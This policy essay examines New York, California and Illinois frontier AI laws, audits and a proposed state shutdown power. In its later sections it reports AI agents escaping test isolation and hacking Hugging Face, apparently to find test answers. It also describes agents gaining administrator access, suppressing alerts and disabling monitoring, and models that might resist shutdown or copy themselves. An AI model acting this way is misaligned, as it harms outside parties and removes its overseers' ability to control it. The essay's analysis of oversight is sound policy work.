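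The Department has built a specialist team before. Its virtual-currency unit became one of the largest supervisory teams of its kind in the world, according to Blockworks' *New York DFS chief Adrienne Harris to step down*. The Department also has experience confronting rich companies. It collected $575 million in penalties over five years, by its own count in *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). It can also use its existing expertise to protect people before they are harmed. In September 2026, it warned banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model may be a reason to update their cybersecurity risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

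The objection is therefore weak against the office New York created, because lawyers with some technical help can check whether a company filed a report or kept a promise. It would be much stronger against an office that had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, and running a disclosure system won't show New York whether it could staff such an office.

### Sharing reports with other states

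States could also make better use of scarce experts by sharing what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards for a test.

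The RAISE Act allows the office to pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, after considering factors such as how severe an incident was and whether the danger is continuing. A state with no AI law of its own could then learn about a threat to its hospitals or power companies. Even California might benefit, because its reporting deadline is longer, so New York could hear of an incident up to 12 days earlier.

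Sharing reports between states doesn't help if nobody has to file them. The amended act might not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, although the 2025 bill probably would have. The act also can't guarantee that shared reports stay confidential. It exempts them from New York's public records law, but a copy in Texas would be subject to Texas law. Before sending a report that described, for example, how a model had escaped its developer's controls, New York would need to know that the receiving state could keep it secret.

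## Disclosure laws and outside audits in California and Illinois

Illinois modeled its law on California's SB 53, and New York did the same when it amended its own. California fines large developers that hide required information, lie about catastrophic risk or break their own safety frameworks. From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. These rules apply before anyone gets hurt, but they mostly hold developers to commitments they wrote themselves, and none of the three states has an office that decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

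### The 2025 California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders to work out what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify." The state would rely on developers' expertise and have independent parties check their claims.

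They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and pre-release testing, because the industry had not settled on what to publish. They wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also wanted a system for reporting harm after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. They said any threshold that determined whom the rules covered should be easy to replace as the technology changed.

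Bommasani and colleagues also responded in the report to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence. They argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as past harm, so a state could justify acting before a disaster. But the report's eight principles include no power to approve, delay or stop a model. Most of them would help the state learn about danger without specifying how it should respond.

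### What SB 53 punishes

Senator Wiener's SB 53 turned many of these ideas into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill a "light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for developers' safety plans. The plans only have to cover certain subjects. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these include how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and makes sure its own staff follow the plan.

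The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

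Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will attack every new model for two weeks before release, but the developer releases one after five days to keep up with a competitor. Even if nobody misuses the model, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million without proving that it was dangerous or that nine more days of testing would have revealed anything. The final text of SB 1047 would not have allowed this fine.

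Suppose a second company's framework promises only whatever testing the company considers appropriate, and its staff test the model for an afternoon before releasing it. The company would probably owe no penalty because it followed its framework, although its model received far less scrutiny than the first company's. It couldn't leave testing out of the framework altogether, and it would break the law if it described an afternoon's work as rigorous. But if a company writes a weak rule, follows it and describes it honestly, the attorney general has little to sue over.

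The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have limited this by requiring developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail." The final law requires them to describe only how they "approach" each subject, so they can be more general. Some developers will still make precise promises to reassure customers or employees, but they take on a legal risk that vaguer competitors avoid.

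A developer has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, so it can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it shortly beforehand. The first company could apparently cut its promised testing from two weeks to five days on March 1, release the model on March 6, and publish the change on March 31. The attorney general might argue that the published version still applied on March 6, but SB 53 would be stronger if a weakened promise took effect only after publication.

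SB 53 contains no general duty to take reasonable care. A judge can decide whether a company followed its framework but not whether the framework was good enough. Brookings, a think tank, therefore overstates what a court can do when it argues that the law turns abstract debates about catastrophe into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate." Its praise for the yearly updates and quarterly summaries is better supported, because they give the state regular information instead of a single filing.

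### The first year

Much of that information is confidential, so outsiders can only partly judge the first year. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027, and no official count of reports is due before then. Any fine the attorney general has imposed under SB 53 has attracted little notice. An absence of fines wouldn't prove that developers are complying, because few outsiders could tell if a company had cut a test short.

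John Bailey's October 2026 report for the think tank AEI treats disclosure as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. In November, another think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer, who had also helped lead the writing of the 2025 report, led the guide's 13 writers. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last. It says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

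The second of these, the vagueness problem, was still unresolved more than ten months after developers first had to comply. Officials learn little from a framework that satisfies the law without committing the company to anything in particular, and the attorney general has little in it to enforce.

Ziosi and the other writers also say that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their point, since SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. The version of the bill from a year earlier probably would have, because it covered a loss of control that damaged property or finances as well as one that hurt people, but the legislature removed that wording.

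By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said the existing rules were not enough. It is hard to argue that SB 53 requires too much when the largest developers it covers want it to require more, although companies can have selfish reasons to want regulation, such as burdening smaller rivals.

### From California's abandoned audits to the Illinois law

California came close to requiring outside audits in 2025. Committee amendments to SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give what the committee called a nascent industry time to grow, but the final law dropped it. Audit requirements were also removed from bills on health-care software and companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee found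 that no attempt to require such audits in California had succeeded as of July 2026.

Illinois went ahead first when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 that month. He complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law, Capitol News Illinois reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the yearly audit the most significant difference between the Illinois law and those in California and New York. Illinois also requires large developers to let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and to update those employees every month.

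The duties to have a framework and to be audited both begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The first audit reports might therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029, and the state emergency management agency might have seen few of them when it writes its own first report, due by January 1, 2029.

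### One audit from start to finish

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly sets out the steps of an audit. Suppose the developer that promised two weeks of outside attacks hires an auditor in March 2028.

The developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

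The auditor then checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. But it can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because a stolen document could reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards. However, an auditor who can't take notes will have trouble defending a critical finding later.

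In this case, the auditor compares the testing records with the release dates and finds that one of the developer's four new models received five days of attacks instead of fourteen. The report has to describe that deviation, explain why it happened, and recommend any improvements. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also assess the company's internal controls, describe the auditor's methods, and disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit.

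If the developer receives the report on September 1, it has until October 1 to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain in general terms what kind of information it removed and why. The act entitles officials to the redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full one. Illinois exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

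The report has no automatic consequences. The model stays on the market, and the developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations. But the report gives the attorney general good evidence that the developer broke its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalty, according to an earlier version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed.

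This improves on SB 53, under which the attorney general might never have learned about the missing nine days. The audit would also give the developer's safety staff a stronger argument against releasing early, because an outsider would check the dates.

But the audit has two important gaps. First, it covers the section on frameworks and disclosure, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor reviewing the company's plan for identifying and responding to incidents might notice that the company had hidden one, but doesn't have to check whether it reported them all. Second, a system can be dangerous even if its developer has kept its promises. If the outside experts had completed their two weeks of testing and easily defeated the safeguards, the developer might still have complied fully, because it had promised only to run the test.

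An auditor who found something alarming would also have no clear duty to tell the state. The act protects employees who report serious danger, but not auditors who do so, and the developer can require auditors to keep information confidential. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have restricted contracts that stopped outside safety assessors from disclosing information to the attorney general. Illinois could adopt a similar rule to address this problem.

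### California's voluntary auditors

California decided to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills together. Neither law requires developers to get an outside audit, though Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that the state couldn't expect the industry to "grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

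The final text of SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants will have to submit their proposed tests and methods and show that they have enough technical experts. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO, for instance because of a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

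The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for every use of AI. The legislature replaced the proposed commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring knowledge the state lacks, but the companies that employ them will also influence the criteria for their own assessors.

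A developer might hire an IVO to reassure customers or to prepare for a lawsuit. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone claims that an AI system caused harm. A developer could cite a demanding audit it had passed to argue that it had been careful. This gives liability a small role in encouraging precautions, much as Anthropic wanted in 2024.

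The other law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may call themselves an auditor. The agency must open a public registry by January 2029, after which nobody may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not have relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

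| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Large developers must hire an auditor every year | The state may recognize expert auditors as IVOs | Auditors of compliance with state AI law must register |
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes | No | No |
| Key date | Audit duty starts January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registry due by January 1, 2029 |
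| Main sanction | Fine on a developer that skips the audit | IVO can lose its recognition | Auditor can lose its registration |

Illinois needs a way to recognize a competent auditor, and California is creating one. A developer that hired a California IVO for its Illinois audit would have good evidence that the auditor was qualified. But California's criteria aren't due until the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois audits may have to go ahead without them.

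### Judgment and expertise

Critics of the Illinois bill focused on the auditors. At a hearing in May 2026, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI. Legislators then added the rules on competence. A week later, the industry group TechNet still complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

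How subjective an audit is depends mostly on how precisely the developer's framework is written. An auditor can objectively check whether a test lasted fourteen days, but not whether a company applied "appropriate" safeguards. A developer that fears an auditor's personal opinions can write precise rules, although this makes violations easier to catch. Companies that object to subjective audits have a fair point when frameworks are vague, but they decide how vague their own frameworks are.

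Even with a precise framework, the Illinois auditor would still have to judge whether the company has "substantially complied" and whether its statements about catastrophic risk were materially false. Checking those statements may require new tests, and the act doesn't explicitly say that the auditor can test the models. Tests might not settle the question either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but none exist yet for catastrophic AI risk.

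The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their concern about standards was reasonable, but a profession rarely develops before anyone is required to pay for its services. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a legal requirement would attract engineers, security researchers and auditors to the field, as happened with financial audits, and would give insurers an independent basis for judging catastrophic risk. That would also make compulsory insurance more practical.

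With fewer than ten large developers, Illinois needs fewer than ten audits a year, so it doesn't need a large auditing profession. But few people can do these audits, and they change employers. Thirteen people wrote Carnegie's guide. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another, Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. One of the guide's advisers now works for OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but an auditor may end up checking the work of former colleagues or a possible future employer.

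### Depending on the client

The more serious objection is that the developer hires the auditor and can choose another one next year. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Bauer-Kahan said she had heard from evaluators who were careful about what they said because they wanted companies to "let us back in."

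Even with the ban on tying fees to results, auditors depend on their clients for income. If four auditors split eight clients evenly, losing one client could cost an auditor half its income. That risk could put pressure on an auditor even if no developer made a threat. A small market makes it easier to find enough auditors, but it also makes each auditor more dependent on each client.

An outside auditor's independence can be hard to judge. When the research group METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave it free access to its models worth about $400,000, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the gift influenced METR. It doesn't prove that METR went easy on OpenAI, and the inquiry might have been too expensive without it. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in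 the attack, and that model might share the faults METR was looking for.

There is also evidence that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings. In early 2026 METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments," meaning agents running without the company's permission, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. It said that it had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. An Illinois compliance audit would not have to assess whether a company's agents could start rogue deployments.

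But all four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them can stop. Employees can also become less willing to talk to auditors, who learn a great deal from such conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, said that the employees had violated its rules on sensitive information, and said that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

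A legal mandate can secure access but may also encourage companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes when a company is only trying to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan replied, in effect, that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. On this view, the Illinois audit is a reasonable minimum, as long as companies don't use it as an excuse to withdraw the deeper access they have voluntarily given METR and others.

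### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Anthropic and Siegel-Singh both favor pooled funding, in which companies or governments pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Evaluators would no longer be paid directly by the companies they evaluate, but they would still fear not being invited back if developers chose which evaluators to admit. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to let in several evaluation groups, give them the same access as their own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. Several groups would be harder to influence than one, but giving more people access to a model's secrets would increase the risk of a leak.

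A state could go further and assign the auditors itself. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen half of the factories in the experiment, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more accurately, and the factories they audited polluted less.

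The experiment is encouraging, but it changed several things at once. It is also easier to repeat a pollution reading than a judgment about an AI company's safeguards. The method should work best for factual questions, such as whether the developer ran a test and reported the result correctly. A second auditor could check a sample of these answers in a few days.

Illinois could assign auditors to developers without creating a large agency. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could add the auditors' fees to that bill. Officials would draw an auditor at random from a qualified list, and the developer could object only because of a specific conflict of interest or security risk. The random draw would also limit political influence over audits, which worried Anthropic in 2024. Because only a handful of groups are qualified, the same auditor would often return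 to the same company, but it would no longer have to please the company to get the work.

If legislators let developers keep choosing their own auditors, they could at least make it harder to dismiss a critical one. An audit contract could last three years, and the developer could end it early only for serious misconduct. Publicly traded American companies already have to disclose when they change auditors and whether they disagreed with the previous auditor about the accounts. A similar rule for AI would let the attorney general ask why a developer had replaced an auditor shortly after a bad report.

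None of these changes would strengthen a weak framework, since even an independent auditor could only confirm that the company had followed it. To address that, the state would have to set its own minimum standards. California's November 2026 recommendations propose such standards and would also make independent verification compulsory, according to Random Lengths News.

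## California's 2026 plan for emergency shutdown orders

California officials drew up the November recommendations after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in 2026 and broke into other organizations' computers, CalMatters reported. The recommendations would let the state order a developer to stop such agents. The usefulness of that power would depend partly on how quickly someone notices that something has gone wrong.

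### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents in the test got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), a CalMatters commentary, reports figures from METR's later investigation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

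The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The company's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, and that Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models or data. The damage was small, but agents with the same access and a different goal could have done much more.

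The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The filing also lists attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. In another case, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

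OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of those incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. The figure isn't a count of break-ins, because an agent can escape without attacking anyone.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the July attack. The break-in exposed five datasets but involved no death, injury or catastrophe, so only the law's rule on models that deceive their developers could have applied. The agents used a channel that OpenAI had not approved, but evading a control isn't always the same as deceiving the people who set it. The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

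A later discovery fits that rule better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That looks much more like deceiving the developer, although OpenAI could still dispute how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

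Newsom seems to have had similar doubts about the law. In September he asked for a new definition that would include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack," according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI did.

### The suit against OpenAI

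Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the attack. The title page of the complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state claims that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

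SB 53 provides for fines, while the older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines under the older laws could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. But a court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one, because each misleading marketing communication was a separate violation.

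The case is a useful test of enforcement after harm. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave destructively, yet it tested them without adequate safeguards. If the court accepts this, other developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such an attack.

But the process is slow, and the state depends on the company for facts. On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI says that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singles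 it out over something every major AI lab has encountered. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Compensation for the July attack alone would probably be small because the attack did little damage. Bonta mainly wants to change how OpenAI runs future tests, so he is citing past harm as grounds for preventing more. If he wins, a San Francisco judge may have to decide how well a company must isolate a dangerous model. The judge would have no technical staff, and the order would bind only OpenAI, whereas a regulator could set the same rule for every developer.

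### The order and the recommendations

Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 telling the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to state law by November 16. The agencies had to consider placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, verifying the safety documents that companies file, widening the definition of a reportable incident, and requiring a kill switch like the one in SB 1047. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require anyone to install a kill switch.

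The order changed the timetable for two laws Newsom had just signed. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. If the agency meets the first deadline, some developers in Illinois may be able to hire a recognized auditor for their first compulsory audits.

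The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. CalMatters reported that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children.

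| Subject | SB 53 today | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for all large developers |
| Outside checks | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment, by evaluators the state licenses |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days; mostly for death, injury or catastrophe | Usually within 48 hours; loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt |
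| Shutdown | No specific duty or state power | Developers must show they can shut a model down, and the state can order it |
| AI-run AI development | No specific limit | Quarterly reports on computing power, and a standby power to impose a cap |

State standards would stop developers from complying by adopting lax frameworks. Evaluators would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that developers would have to prove they were complying. If they couldn't, a court could bar them from developing models further until they could.

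That comes close to requiring approval, so it matters a great deal what a developer would have to prove. A company can prove that it isolated a test environment or ran a required test, but it can't currently prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so requiring that proof would stop development. Wiblin strongly supports the plan but concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every lab in depth.

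The companies have been polite about the plan without endorsing all of it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention shutdown orders. According to Wiblin, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators with broad access inside every frontier company, which is easier for a company to accept than an official who can turn off its product. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it would help the attorney general develop "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry."

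### How a shutdown order would work

Suppose a California power company finds AI agents in its grid control systems and traces them to a training run at a San Francisco developer. State officials could consider an order if the agents posed an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of them. Officials would first have to find out whether the developer was containing the danger, because the power applies only if a developer cannot or will not do so, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. If the developer stopped the run and the attack ended, the state could not issue an order.

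Suppose instead that the developer insists its agents are harmless. The officials would need "compelling" evidence, according to UA.News. They might have the power company's records and an evaluator's account of the training run. A bill would have to define the standard more exactly, because a judge reviewing the order would need to know whether officials must show that a catastrophe is likely or only that they have good reason to fear one.

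The bill would also have to name the official who signs the order. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate because it already receives incident reports and works around the clock in other emergencies. But under the plan, the same office would investigate every shutdown afterward, so it would be reviewing its own decision. The attorney general could also be in an awkward position if suing the company that receives the order. The governor could instead sign on the emergency office's advice, and someone independent could help lead the later inquiry.

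Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. They might first order the developer to cut the training run off from the internet. If the agents could still reach the grid, officials could order the developer to end the run. They could not also shut down the developer's public chatbot unless it was part of the threat.

The order would take effect immediately. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction against it but would have to comply while the court considered the request. Once the imminent danger passed, the state would have to withdraw the order. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

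### False alarms

A mistaken shutdown could be expensive. Let *C* be the cost of an order, *H* the harm from the disaster that officials fear, and *p* the chance that the order prevents it. The order is worth its cost if *p × H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *C/H*. The figures below are invented.

| | Stop a widely used model for three days | Stop one research run for three days |
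|---|---|---|
| Cost of the order | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Harm if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Lowest chance of preventing it that justifies the order | 3% | 0.03% |

On these numbers, stopping the public model would be worthwhile even if 30 out of 33 such orders were false alarms, because the disaster would be so large. The table also gives a reason to require stronger evidence for some orders than for others. A state that needed compelling evidence to pause a single research run for a weekend would often wait too long, but it seems reasonable to require such evidence before cutting off millions of customers.

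These calculations leave out some drawbacks of shutdown orders. If officials issued orders often, developers might report problems more slowly or argue over every report. Security teams could lose a tool they were using to repair their own systems. Officials also can't measure *p* precisely, and a nervous official could use a very large *H* to justify almost any order.

The phrase "loss of control" needs particular care. OpenAI alone reported more than 80 such incidents, and none became a catastrophe. If every escape from a test environment counted as a serious risk, officials would dozens of times have had grounds to consider a shutdown order. They should get a report of each escape, as the plan proposes, but they should order a shutdown only if something more happens, such as agents repeatedly returning after the developer has tried to stop them.

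### Political pressure

An official could also misuse the power to punish a company or to look tough. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) reports that several possible Democratic contenders are proposing stronger AI rules. Shutting down a famous chatbot would be an easy way to get attention. A governor could also privately threaten an order to win an unrelated concession, and no court would review the threat.

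But officials would also have reasons to hold back. AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of the national total, and half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A governor who shut down either company could damage the state's finances, so underuse of shutdown orders may be a bigger problem than overuse.

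Court review and the least-restrictive rule are the plan's main protections against abuse. A bill could strengthen them by giving each emergency order a fixed expiry date. Without one, an official can keep an order in force by never deciding that the danger has passed. Oldham's ballot proposal would have ended an emergency order after 14 days unless officials held a hearing. The state could also publish its reasons after each order, with dangerous technical details removed, and report every formal warning to the legislature. Publication would help expose officials who had been too timid or had acted for political reasons.

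### Due process

The Constitution normally requires the government to give a business notice and a hearing before taking its property or stopping its work. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In 1908, in a case about 47 barrels of poultry, it held that Chicago could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without a prior hearing. The owner could sue afterward if the food had been sound. In 1981 the Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

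California's plan also puts the shutdown first and the hearing afterward. Wiblin still expects companies to challenge it on due process grounds. The 1981 decision is encouraging for the state, but the Court relied on the law's specific criteria for an emergency as well as on the prompt hearing. A bill that let officials act against any "dangerous" model, with no deadline for a hearing, would be much easier to challenge in court.

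A judge will also find an AI emergency harder to assess than rotten food. The evidence may consist of thousands of pages of agents' messages, and some of it may reveal how to repeat the attack. The court could hear that part in private and appoint its own technical expert. The judge would still have to decide quickly, because a week's delay could cost an innocent developer a great deal of money, but an injunction granted by mistake could allow a dangerous model to be restarted.

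The state would have to decide who pays when officials order a shutdown by honest mistake. Compensating a blameless developer would be fairer, but it might make officials afraid to act. One compromise would be to compensate developers only when a court found that officials had ignored the evidence or ordered more than the danger required.

### Customers and copies

A hospital that uses an AI model to summarize patients' records can't easily replace it at short notice, so even a justified shutdown could hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger. The least-restrictive rule helps, because officials might only need to disable the model's access to outside tools or switch customers to an older version. The plan would also require each developer to have a tested shutdown procedure, and a bill could require that procedure to include a fallback for hospitals and emergency services.

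The recent escapes suggest that many orders wouldn't affect customers. The agents in the July attack and the September 20 escape ran mainly on unreleased models. Stopping them would have delayed OpenAI's research but not interrupted ChatGPT. The hardest cases would involve a public model that criminals had learned to use for something catastrophic, because millions of other people would be using the same model.

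Copies of the model are a more serious limit on shutdown orders. The developer can stop a model behind an attack if it is still on the developer's computers, but an order to the developer won't stop a copy if someone has stolen the weights or the model has copied them to another computer. According to Wiblin, the November plan addresses this before the emergency by requiring developers to test how a shutdown could fail. They would have to consider whether the model could resist or copy itself elsewhere, and whether an outsider could take over the shutdown controls.

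Those tests are valuable, but they can't bring back weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. Even if the state ordered the developer to take down its page, thousands of people might already have the file. For open models, the useful time to intervene is before publication. The state can use an emergency power then only if the danger is already imminent, so it would have to rely on its safety standards instead.

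### Whether officials could act in time

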